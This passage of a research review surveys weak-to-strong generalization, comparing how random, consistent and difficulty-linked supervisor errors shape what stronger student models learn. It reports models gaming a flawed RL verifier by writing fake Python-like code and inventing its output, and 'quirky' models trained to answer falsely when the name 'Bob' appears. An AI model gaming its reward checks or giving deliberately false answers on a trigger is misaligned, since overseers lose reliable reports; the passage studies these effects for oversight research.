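In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation as easy as they could. They ended every prompt with "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", depending on the weak model's prediction, followed by "What do you think?" The student still trained on the weak model's labels, so it could match every label by repeating the judgment in the prompt.

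Plain fine-tuning gave a mean PGR of 0.002 ± 0.003, so the students did almost exactly as well as their supervisors. On the original tasks, where the prompts didn't contain the label, mean PGR was about 0.2.

The confidence loss did little better, with a mean PGR of 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. It produced worthwhile gains on several tasks but did poorly on most. The drop suggests that the method's success in the main experiments depended heavily on supervisors being hard for students to imitate.

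This is the most direct of the three tests of the imitation conjecture, because it keeps the task, the student and the weak labels the same and changes only how easy the labels are to predict. The other two experiments change the labels.

This is still an extreme case, because the student reads the supervisor's label and never needs to learn when or why the supervisor makes mistakes. A superhuman model would have to predict what a human rater would say, and it would sometimes be wrong. The experiment therefore shows how little plain fine-tuning achieves when imitation takes no effort, but not how fast PGR falls as imitation gets easier. Researchers could measure that by putting an unreliable guess at the supervisor's label in the prompt and varying how often the guess is right.

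### Later evidence from other kinds of training

A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct replication of these three experiments on open models, but researchers have repeated the main weak-to-strong experiment. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on every language dataset that left room for improvement, 21 in all. Goel and colleagues used supervisors of one to three billion parameters and students of seven to nine billion. Both teams used the errors small models naturally make. The most direct weak-to-strong evidence on error patterns therefore still comes from OpenAI's closed models of 2023.

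Researchers were comparing labels with matched error rates before weak-to-strong research began. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) compared two sets of labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One set came from a neural network trained to 90% accuracy, whose errors depended on the image. For the other, the experimenters kept each correct label with 90% probability and otherwise drew a label at random from all ten classes. The random draw was sometimes right, so about 91% of these labels were correct, slightly more than the network's 90%.

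In that experiment, the regular errors did no more harm than the random ones. The weak labels supplemented a set of correct labels, and both kinds of weak label made error fall faster as the number of correct labels grew. The exponent for this decrease rose from 0.46 to 0.97 with the network's labels and from 0.45 to 0.81 with the random errors. One possible reason is that a learner with some correct labels can find and correct for regular mistakes but not random ones. A student trained only on weak labels has no correct labels to help it do this.

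Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the effects of random and consistent label errors on fine-tuning Laya, a 395-million-parameter language model. Laya chooses among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. It scored 86.9% when trained on 2,818 correct labels, where "correct" meant the answer another language model had intended. Changing a random fifth of the labels to any other option lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Changing a random fifth to one fixed, easily confused option for each correct answer lowered it by 7.4 points. Random errors in 40% of the labels lowered it by 8.7 points, only slightly more than the consistent errors did at half the rate.

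If the altered labels are treated as a supervisor that is right 80% of the time, these results give a PGR of about 0.5 for the random errors and slightly below 0 for the consistent ones. But the consistent errors were consistent only in which wrong answer replaced the correct one. They still fell on random items, and the correct answer remained four times as common as the wrong one, so a student with unlimited data should average out both kinds.

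Consistent errors probably did more damage than random ones because there was so little data. On the questions with twelve possible topics, random errors give each wrong topic less than 2% of the labels for a given correct topic, while consistent errors give one wrong topic 20%. Consistent errors therefore leave the correct topic with a smaller lead over its closest rival, which is easier to lose in a small sample. Khan and Misri ran each condition only once. They also chose the confusable options using the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. They didn't test a fixed but implausible wrong option, so the results can't separate the effect of consistency from the effect of plausibility.

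A model's own past mistakes can also do more harm than random ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learning addition still performed well when random numbers of the same length replaced up to 80% of the correct answers. With equal amounts of data and training, models trained on self-generated answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. The supervisor was no weaker than the student, so the comparison is evidence about error patterns but not about weak-to-strong generalization.

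### Equal error rates can hide unequal information

In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) made the closest later use of the control with a real model's errors. Their supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a 400-million-parameter model trained on medical images and text. They compared its labels with correct labels randomly flipped at its error rate, and mixed a small number of untouched correct labels into both sets. The students were smaller image classifiers, so this was not a weak-to-strong experiment either.

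They scored the students by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The ranges below cover different numbers of added correct labels, up to 1,000.

| Images | Share of wrong labels | Student's AUC with random errors | Student's AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lymph-node tissue, with or without cancer | 27.2% | 0.938–0.958 | 0.841–0.854 |
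| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | 20.5% | 0.782–0.813 | 0.592–0.738 |
| Chest X-rays, fifteen labels | 28.3% | 0.575–0.600 | 0.619–0.627 |

The results on tissue images fit the earlier ones. BiomedCLIP's AUC was 0.84, and students trained mostly on its labels scored about the same. In a related test of six student architectures, from 8 million to 89 million parameters, scores stayed between 0.841 and 0.865, so making the student larger did not overcome the supervisor's errors. Students trained on labels with random errors at the same rate were far more accurate.

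The comparison for skin lesions is harder to interpret because BiomedCLIP's labels were coarse as well as biased. The model judged only whether a lesion was malignant or benign, and Xu and colleagues applied that judgment across eight diagnoses. Randomly flipped labels still carried information about the specific diagnosis, which may explain part of their advantage.

On the chest X-rays, students did better with BiomedCLIP's errors than with random ones. Most of the conditions are rare, so random flips create far more false positives than there are true cases. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition, flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 14 true positives and creates about 277 false ones, so only about one positive label in twenty is correct. BiomedCLIP's labels distinguished normal from abnormal scans, which gave some information about many of the conditions. With 100 correct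 labels added, AUC for one condition, lung consolidation, was 0.752 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.534 with random flips.

Matching the overall error rate is therefore not enough to make two label sets comparable when classes are unbalanced. Experimenters also need to match false positives and false negatives within each class. Burns and colleagues largely avoided this difficulty because they used two-choice tasks with roughly equal classes. When tasks have several possible answers, experimenters also need to match how the wrong answers are distributed, since Khan and Misri's results suggest that two supervisors can be wrong equally often and still distribute their wrong answers very differently.

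### When the student changes the error rate

In reinforcement learning, a matched error rate may hold only at the start of training, because the model can move toward answers that the supervisor wrongly accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems. A verifier, a program with chosen errors built in, checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

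In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. So did rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. The damage was greater when the verifier consistently accepted wrong answers with a particular feature. Accuracy was 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% with one that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python".

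The two words had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. Answers beginning with "Certainly" still contained mostly sound arithmetic. To trigger the other error, the model wrote Python-like code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this association by comparing the true reward of answers that contained a trigger with the average for the same problem. Triggers that were common at the start and went with worse answers led to collapse. When common triggers went with better answers, performance usually levelled off below its normal maximum.

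One comparison shows that a verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well training will go. Egashira and colleagues had a verifier accept wrong answers within a set distance above or below the right one. They then halved the interval so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side. The second verifier made strictly fewer errors on any fixed set of answers, yet training against it gave worse results. They suggest that the one-sided error pushed the models toward consistent over- or underestimation.

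Gupta and Joshi similarly concluded from 58 studies of verifier errors that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They took their distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so their survey extends that framework to other studies but doesn't test it independently. The survey also includes exceptions for both kinds of error. Random errors affecting 30% of questions made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, while Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points on a mathematics benchmark at 40%. Incomplete software tests regularly accepted wrong programs, but accuracy on new problems didn't suffer, and the model didn't learn to exploit the gaps over 800 training steps.

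The direction of the errors can also matter. Gupta and Joshi cite coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, who matched verifiers on 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. When that quantity was 0.3, models scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The evidence comes from many studies, but 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

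## Supervisors with consistent misconceptions

A misconception sometimes gives the right answer, unlike the flipped labels in most of the experiments with matched error rates. A pupil who thinks that a bigger denominator makes a bigger fraction will wrongly say that 1/8 is larger than 1/4, but will correctly say that 3/4 is larger than 1/2.

Researchers have built supervisors with consistent misconceptions either by writing the wrong rule as a short program and labeling data with it, or by fine-tuning a language model until it reasons by the rule. The program always follows its rule, but it only works on tasks that someone has reduced to a formula. The language model can handle more varied questions, but it may learn the rule badly or apply it in the wrong places.

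### Writing the wrong rule as a program

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 12 sets of two-choice questions for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). Every question has a correct label and a second label produced by a wrong rule, which they chose to be a somewhat plausible mistake.

| Question | Wrong rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's most populous city |
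| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above 0 |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Does the first sentence imply or contradict the second? | Contradict if the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
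| Did this author write this book? | Yes if the author's first name is right |
| Is this arithmetic result correct? (five tasks) | Yes if it equals the correct result with the first digit raised by one |

Under the negation rule, "A man is asleep" would wrongly count as contradicting "The man is not awake" and as implying "The man is running". The rule is still right fairly often, because the people who wrote the contradictions in this dataset tended to use negation.

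For 38 + 25, the addition rule accepts only 73 instead of the correct sum, 63. For 245 + 312, it accepts 657 instead of 557.

| Statement | Correct label | Label from the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| 38 + 25 = 63 | True | False |
| 38 + 25 = 73 | False | True |
| 245 + 312 = 557 | True | False |
| 245 + 312 = 657 | False | True |
| 245 + 312 = 547 | False | False |

Mallen and colleagues made statements like the last one by taking either the correct sum or the rule's sum and replacing a random digit. The two labels agree only on these statements. Without them, the wrong labels would be the opposite of the correct ones, and a student could recover the truth by swapping "True" and "False".

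The addition rule would need some changes before it could serve as a weak supervisor. It rejects every correct sum, so it is right only about sums that are wrong under both the rule and ordinary arithmetic. A dataset of 10% correct sums, 10% sums that the rule accepts and 80% that are neither would make the supervisor right 80% of the time. But a student that answered "False" to everything would then score 90%, for a PGR of 0.5, without doing any addition. Asking the student to produce the sum instead of judging one would avoid this, as would limiting the misconception to some sums, such as those that involve carrying.

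### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of the 12 tasks, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to give the correct label when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and the label from the wrong rule when it contained "Bob". The resulting models made the systematic errors only when "Bob" was in the prompt. The researchers did not use the wrong labels to supervise a stronger model.

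Mallen and colleagues tested whether a model still represents the correct answer while it gives Bob's. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). They trained the probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. Probes on the middle layers mostly reported the correct answers, whereas they would have reported Bob's if the activations had encoded only the model's coming output. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

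The best probe, which compared the activations after a "true" answer with those after a "false" one, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Results varied by task, from 0.92 for sentiment and hemispheres to 0.49 for subtraction and 0.40 for the science questions. Probes trained without labels did worse on average.

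Mallen and colleagues call these figures PGR, but they differ from the PGR of a student trained on misconceived labels. Here the bias is in the student, which is the quirky model itself, and the probes were trained on contexts in which it was truthful. The floor is a probe trained on Bob's labels, and the ceiling is a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts.

The result does show that a model can learn to output a misconception and still represent the correct answer internally. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts reached an AUC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. This is encouraging for recovering the truth from a student that has learned its supervisor's errors. However, the prompts with Alice continually trained every quirky model to answer correctly. A student trained only on labels from a supervisor with misconceptions gets no such training,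 so its knowledge of the right answer might fade.

On the capitals and authors tasks, the floor and ceiling were so close that the recovered share was meaningless (−1.03 and −2.76 for the best probe). Mallen and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels that were hard for the models to learn, and compare it to weak-to-strong generalization. Another possible reason for the capitals result is that a region's largest city is often its capital, so the wrong rule often gives the correct answer.

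### Training a model to hold a misconception

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on the output of MalAlgoLib, a program that solves 16 types of linear equation one step at a time. To simulate a misconception, the program replaces one correct step with a wrong one, then continues correctly. The 20 misconceptions come from published studies of pupils' algebra.

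One misconception is that the number outside a bracket multiplies only the first term inside it. The equation 2(x + 4) = 12 expands to 2x + 8 = 12, so x = 2. A pupil with this misconception writes 2x + 4 = 12 and gets x = 4.

Liu and colleagues first trained three language models, with four to eight billion parameters each, to solve at least 90% of the equations correctly. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 to 3,200 worked solutions containing a single misconception. They measured how often each model gave the answer the misconception implies, and how often it still solved equations correctly.

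The models learned the misconceptions but applied them too broadly. As a model got better at reproducing an error, it got worse at types of equation to which the error doesn't apply. Adding correct examples largely fixed this, even with only one correct example for every four misconceived ones. The models then reproduced the misconception 90–95% of the time where it applied and recovered most of their accuracy on other types of equation.

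Training on ten misconceptions at once did not cause the same damage. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models increasingly reproduced all ten, while their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model tell right from wrong reasoning. The prompts may also explain part of the result. Several of the ten misconceptions apply to the same equations, so a model can reproduce a particular one only if the prompt indicates which is wanted. In that respect the models are similar to the quirky models, but with more than two characters.

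A model given a single misconception and some correct examples is more useful as a weak supervisor than one given ten misconceptions, because it makes the same mistake without being told to. The latter looks more like a potential human simulator.

The models also needed worked steps in their training data. When Liu and colleagues trained them on final answers alone, they reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even with 1,600 examples, and less than 1% of the time for some misconceptions. One reason may be that different rules can lead to the same final answer. In the equation above, a pupil who multiplies only the second term writes x + 8 = 12 and also gets x = 4. Another reason may be that a model of this size can't do several steps of algebra without writing them down, whether the rule is right or wrong. A comparison with models trained on correct final answers would help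 separate the two explanations.

Supervisors who give only verdicts can pass on a misconception. The quirky models learned most of their wrong rules from one-word labels. They only had to judge a proposed answer, whereas Liu and colleagues' models had to produce one. Raters in RLHF also judge answers that someone else has written, so the quirky models are closer to them in this respect.

### Generating misconceptions without a rulebook

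Most subjects have no equivalent of MalAlgoLib. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, describe a method called MISTAKE that has a language model invent misconceptions and then check them. It needs questions with correct answers, but no examples of human errors for training. For each question it does the following:

1. The model proposes three wrong answers. Asked for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27, it might propose 17.
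2. It infers a misconception that would explain each answer, such as "the range is the largest number in the list".
3. It answers the question again as a pupil with that misconception would.
4. If this gives the same wrong answer, the example gets more weight in training. If it gives the correct answer, the method drops the example.

Ross and Andreas used these examples to fine-tune one model to simulate pupils and another to infer misconceptions, then repeated the process with the new models for four rounds. They tested the resulting models on an Eedi dataset of 1,857 school mathematics questions, for which teachers had written the wrong options and described the misconceptions behind many of them.

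The gains were modest. Given a description of a misconception, Llama-3.1-8B chose the matching wrong option 40.8% of the time before training and 44.4% afterwards. Its score for inferring the misconception from a wrong answer rose from 0.178 to 0.204, where 1 means it always ranks the right misconception first. The largest improvement was in writing wrong answers, where the share that matched an option written by a teacher was 22.6% without the check and 37.1% with it.

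Larger models are better at simulating a given misconception, but they still do it much less reliably than they solve the problems. GPT-4.1 answered 92.4% of the questions correctly but picked the answer that fitted a given misconception only 66.3% of the time. If either model served as a weak supervisor, many of its labels would not follow the experimenter's chosen misconception, and the mixture of errors would make any PGR hard to interpret. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tests a simulated learner's faithfulness by whether it keeps its misconception when someone corrects it.

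In *KASER*, Duan, Fernandez and Lan (2026) instead trained a model on real learners' errors. Their data were over 22,000 first attempts at programming exercises by about 700 undergraduates. They used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter coding model to write the program a particular student would write, given an estimate of what that student knew. The reward combined similarity to the student's real program, overlap between the errors in the two programs, and variety among the model's attempts.

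To measure the overlap, Duan and colleagues divided the number of errors the two programs shared by the number that appeared in either. If a student forgot a return statement and a closing brace, and the model forgot only the return statement, the overlap would be 0.5. KASER averaged 0.157 on the Java exercises and 0.178 on the Python ones, compared with 0.115 and 0.153 for ordinary fine-tuning on the students' programs. The errors KASER produced in Java were ones the students had made, but it missed about 80% of their logical errors and 90% of their syntax errors.

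The model kept reverting to correct code. In one example, ordinary fine-tuning produced a correct program for three students with very different levels of knowledge. The students' mistakes were varied and many of their programs were correct, so for a given exercise the correct version may have been more common than any particular mistake. The example therefore doesn't establish that a capable model resists human error even when it trains on it. KASER predicted which errors would appear somewhere among all the students' attempts at an exercise (an overlap of 0.75 in Java) much better than it predicted who would make them.

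### What happens to a strong student

No published experiment appears to have trained a strong student on labels from a supervisor with a known, human-like misconception and measured PGR. The closest thing to an estimate comes from treating Liu and colleagues' wrong rule as the supervisor and the language model as the student. The student could already solve the equations, and after training it copied 90–95% of the supervisor's errors. If the ceiling is perfect accuracy, PGR is at most 0.05 to 0.10.

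This calculation shows that a model can learn a misconception despite its existing knowledge of algebra. It doesn't show what would happen in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment, because Liu and colleagues chose the number of misconceived examples so that the model would learn the misconception. They also supplied worked steps, which most weak supervisors don't. The results without steps can't be converted into a PGR, because a student that doesn't reproduce the misconceived answer may give either the correct answer or a different wrong one.

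Any resistance to a misconception probably has to come from what the student already knows, because training on next-word prediction alone does not seem to favour correct answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. In one set of problems, the incorrect solutions contained random errors. In the other, a single false rule produced all the incorrect solutions to each type of problem.

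Krestnikov compared the probability that a model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the incorrect solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed the false rule. The small shortfall from 50% came from the length of the solutions. Larger models, up to three billion parameters, still showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule.

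The gap was wider when the models had to write out a solution. Models trained with random errors were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule. This fits the argument about most common labels, since random errors usually leave the correct answer as the most common one, while a consistent rule leaves the correct and false answers tied. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

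One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, was an exception, and the correct solution got 55.6%. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a rule explain the difference. These models had no earlier training that might have taught them arithmetic, so the experiment describes how a student with no prior knowledge of the task would behave. It also had no weaker supervisor or measured ceiling, so it gives no PGR.

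A pretrained student can correct some rules written as code. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by giving those two words all the weight. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of sentence meaning does better than the rule.

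They attribute this to the influence of correctly labelled neighbours, described earlier. For example, the rule labels "an incredible waste of money" positive and "a horrible waste of money" negative, but the student represents the two phrases as nearly the same. The proof assumes that the supervisor labels most examples in each class correctly.

This suggests that students will correct crude shortcuts more easily than misconceptions about a subject. If the supervisor multiplies only the first term in every bracket, all similar equations will have wrong labels, so any correction has to come from the student's prior knowledge of algebra.

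Experiments with image classifiers partly support this. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, the supervisor acquired its bias from skewed training data. For example, only 5% of its bird pictures had an unusual background, so it could learn to classify by the background instead of the bird. When the students' own pictures were skewed in the same way, students trained on the supervisor's labels outperformed it on average on all four datasets. Their advantage shrank as their pictures became more balanced. One likely reason is that balanced data contain more birds on unusual backgrounds, which the supervisor tends to mislabel. The study reports gains in accuracy instead of PGR, and it trained only the final layer of each student.

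Evidence from text classification is less encouraging. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) tested BERT, an early pretrained language model. Accuracy fell by only about 10% when the experimenters injected 70% wrong labels, but by up to 35% on Hausa text when weak supervision (cheap automatic labelling) got 50% of the labels wrong. We would expect a larger drop with automatic labelling if its errors are more regular than the injected ones. But the two figures come from different datasets and languages, and BERT may have known too little Hausa to correct anything.

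MalAlgoLib already has most of what a direct test would need: a known wrong rule, correct answers and control over how often the rule applies. For example, the wrong rule of multiplying only the first term in a bracket affects two of its 16 types of equation. If all types are equally common and the rule always changes the answer, a supervisor that follows it scores 87.5%. A student that copies the misconception but also applies it too widely, as Liu and colleagues' models did, might get another 5% of the equations wrong and score 82.5%. If the ceiling is 100%, the student's PGR is −0.4.

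The comparison group would train on the same number of wrong answers, spread across all types of equation. Running both groups with and without worked steps would show whether a student needs to see the faulty reasoning to copy it. People with a misconception don't always act on it, so the experimenter could also have the supervisor apply its rule to only 40% or 60% of the affected equations, on either side of the one-half threshold. If the student already knows the algebra well, it might get these equations right even at 60%.

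## Supervisors who fail on hard or unfamiliar cases

A pupil who multiplies only the first term in a bracket gets one kind of equation wrong, even when it is easy. A more ordinary pattern is that people make more mistakes as problems get harder or less familiar. Burns and colleagues describe this as a natural type of systematic error, since a strong student model can learn to recognize hard problems and copy how the supervisor answers them.

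To engineer such a supervisor, an experimenter needs a difficulty score for every item and an error rate that rises with it. Educational testing has a standard formula for this, the Rasch model. If the supervisor has ability a and an item has difficulty b, the error rate is

e(b) = 1 / (1 + exp(a − b))

The supervisor gets half the items wrong when their difficulty equals its ability, about 5% when their difficulty is 2.9 units lower, and about 60% when it is 0.4 units higher. The formula doesn't specify which wrong answer the supervisor gives, which largely determines what the student learns.

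### Right on easy items, mostly wrong on hard ones

Suppose a test has four-option questions, half of them easy and half hard. The supervisor's labels are 95% right on the easy questions and 40% right on the hard ones, or 67.5% overall. The student has plenty of data, can tell easy questions from hard ones, and would score 100% after training on correct labels. The supervisor's few errors on easy questions are random, so they average out.

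| Student trains on | Supervisor's errors on hard questions | Score on easy | Score on hard | Overall | PGR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything | Fall evenly on the three wrong options | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Everything | Fall on the 60% of hard questions that contain a recognizable trap | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.08 |
| Everything | Go to one tempting option, on every kind of hard question | 100% | 0% | 50% | −0.54 |
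| Easy questions only | Not used | 100% | h | 50% + h/2 | (h − 35)/65 |

When the supervisor's errors are spread evenly across three wrong options, each gets 20% of the labels and the right option gets 40%. The student learns the right answers even though most of its labels for hard questions are wrong. If 60% of the labels instead go to a single tempting wrong option, the student picks that option every time and does worse than its supervisor.

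Training on only the easy questions avoids the bad labels, but the student then has to answer the hard questions without having seen labels for them. Its score on them depends on how well its training carries over. If it scores 80%, PGR is 0.69. That is much better than the result of training on everything if the supervisor falls for traps, but worse if the supervisor's errors are spread evenly. A developer who knows only that 40% of the hard labels are right therefore can't tell whether to discard them.

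When a question has only two options, all wrong labels for it are the same. Guessing on the hard questions would get 50% of them right, so a supervisor who gets 40% is being misled by something in the questions.

### Measuring difficulty

Burns and colleagues tried three ways of scoring difficulty. For chess puzzles, they used ratings from the website Lichess, which treats each attempt as a game between a person and the puzzle and rates both sides. These ratings come from human play and cover the whole sequence of moves, but the models had to predict only the first move.

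For language tasks, they measured an item's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that reliably got it right after training on correct labels. If the smallest of four models got an item right, the second got it wrong and the two largest got it right, the item's difficulty was the size of the third model.

They also had GPT-4 pick the easier question in each of many pairs, then turned its choices into ratings. They checked these ratings against human difficulty levels, where available, and against a weak model's confidence. The three measures agreed fairly well on reasoning tasks such as MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, but not on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra text sometimes gave small models useful context.

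Later studies found similar disagreement. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings, question length and number of reasoning steps. Models did worse on harder items by every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to existing results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. The difficulty scores had little relation to most human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated with these scores at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH.

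An item's difficulty for people indicates whether to trust its label, while its difficulty for a model indicates how far the student has to generalize. If the two are nearly unrelated, many items that people label badly may be fairly easy for the student, which makes training on the items people find easy more promising. But it is a problem for experiments that choose "hard" items by a model's confidence, as Burns and colleagues did when they flipped labels where the ceiling model was unsure. A supervisor built that way makes errors on items that are hard for a model, which may not be the items a person would get wrong.

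### Training only on easy items

Burns and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which a student trains on correct labels for easy items and is then tested on hard ones. They fine-tuned models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. The models generally improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

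On language tasks, adding harder items to the training set generally raised accuracy, even with the number of items held fixed and every label correct. Large models trained on easy items still often did well. Results looked better when GPT-4's ratings defined difficulty, but Burns and colleagues warn that noise in those ratings, which let some hard items into the easy set, may have helped.

Two studies from 2024 were more optimistic. Hase and colleagues measured the "supervision gap recovered", or SGR:

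SGR = (score after easy training − score with no training) / (score after hard training − score with no training)

All three scores are for the same model on hard test items. Across four question-answering datasets, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. They gave their main model, Llama-2-70B, only eight to ten examples in its prompt, or 160 when they trained it. They think the easy examples brought out knowledge the model already had, which fits the explanation Burns and colleagues give for weak-to-strong generalization.

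SGR uses the untrained student as its baseline, while PGR uses the supervisor. A model that scores 50% untrained, 54% after easy training and 55% after hard training has an SGR of 80%, even though neither kind of training helped much.

Hase and colleagues also tested the effect of noisier labels on hard items, assuming that these were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. They trained a simple classifier on Llama-2-70B's internal representations. On high-school and college science questions, easy data gave better results than hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The experiment varied the rate of errors but not their pattern, so the crossover point could be quite different for a supervisor who repeatedly makes the same kinds of mistake.

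SGR on college-level science questions fell from 74% with eighth-grade training questions to 57% with third-grade ones, which suggests a limit.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used labels on easy problems to train both a solver and a reward model, which scores solutions. They treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The reward model was still useful for choosing among candidate solutions to the hard problems. With it, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test set covering all five levels. Reinforcement learning against such a reward model also beat ordinary fine-tuning on solutions from all five levels. Their explanation is that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They assume that human labels on the easy problems are reliable.

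Kordi and colleagues challenged these results in 2025. They sorted each benchmark's items into ten bins by their difficulty for models, fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bins. As the gap grew, the benefit faded, and accuracy eventually fell below the model's score before fine-tuning. This happened in both directions, so training on hard items didn't reliably help with easy ones either. Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated transfer because human ratings grouped items that differ widely in difficulty for models.

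That criticism matters less for oversight than for the theory of generalization. A human supervisor can trust labels on items people find easy, so a developer would have to use the human split. Kordi and colleagues also fine-tuned models that had already been instruction-tuned, and some bins were small, with only 117 questions per bin for the ARC science benchmark. Training on one ARC bin changed accuracy on the others very little. The study didn't compare each result with training on data of the same difficulty as the test bin, so it's hard to tell whether transfer failed or fine-tuning had little to add.

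*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a result similar to Kordi and colleagues' for a different kind of training, on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on them. Students trained only on grade-school mathematics, or only on extremely hard problems, generally did worse than students trained on a mixture.

### What easy labels leave open

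Another weakness of easy items is that several rules can fit them equally well. People usually get these items right, so correct labels on them don't rule out the human simulator.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used probes, the same kind of simple classifier that Mallen and colleagues trained on easy questions and applied to hard ones. They trained the probes on correctly labelled number comparisons, then used them to judge harder material to which they had added a distraction. They also tested methods that use no labels.

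In one test, each grade-school math problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is worrying for oversight because what people believe may also be salient to the model.

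In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Predictions from nearly every method, including the easy-to-hard probes, followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

When 99% or 100% of the available computer commands were safe, the easy-to-hard probe separated malicious commands from safe ones with an AUC of 0.87 using a 70-billion-parameter model, while no other method exceeded 0.75. The probe did well because it was trained on easy data instead of the unbalanced set. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, which might behave differently.

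Some tasks may have no suitable easy version. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research questions whose answers people can't reliably judge. It argues that models' success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is weak evidence that training on checkable problems carries over to these questions, because people can judge writing well enough to train models on it directly. The paper offers an argument, not an experiment, but it identifies a gap in the studies above, which all needed correct answers to their hard questions to score the student.

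### Hard problems with mostly wrong answers

In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) found a case where a supervisor's labels on hard problems were worth keeping even though most of them were wrong. They gave an eight-billion-parameter model some basic mathematical training, then fine-tuned it on either worked solutions to hard problems or solutions to easier subtasks taken from the same problems. They controlled the share of solutions with a wrong final answer by replacing correct solutions with incorrect ones that language models had written.

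Hard problems were better training data than subtasks on all five test sets. They beat subtasks with 10% of the final answers wrong even when 90% of their own were wrong, by about 11 percentage points on MATH. Changing the share of wrong answers moved MATH accuracy by at most 4.6 points for the hard problems and 9.4 for the subtasks.

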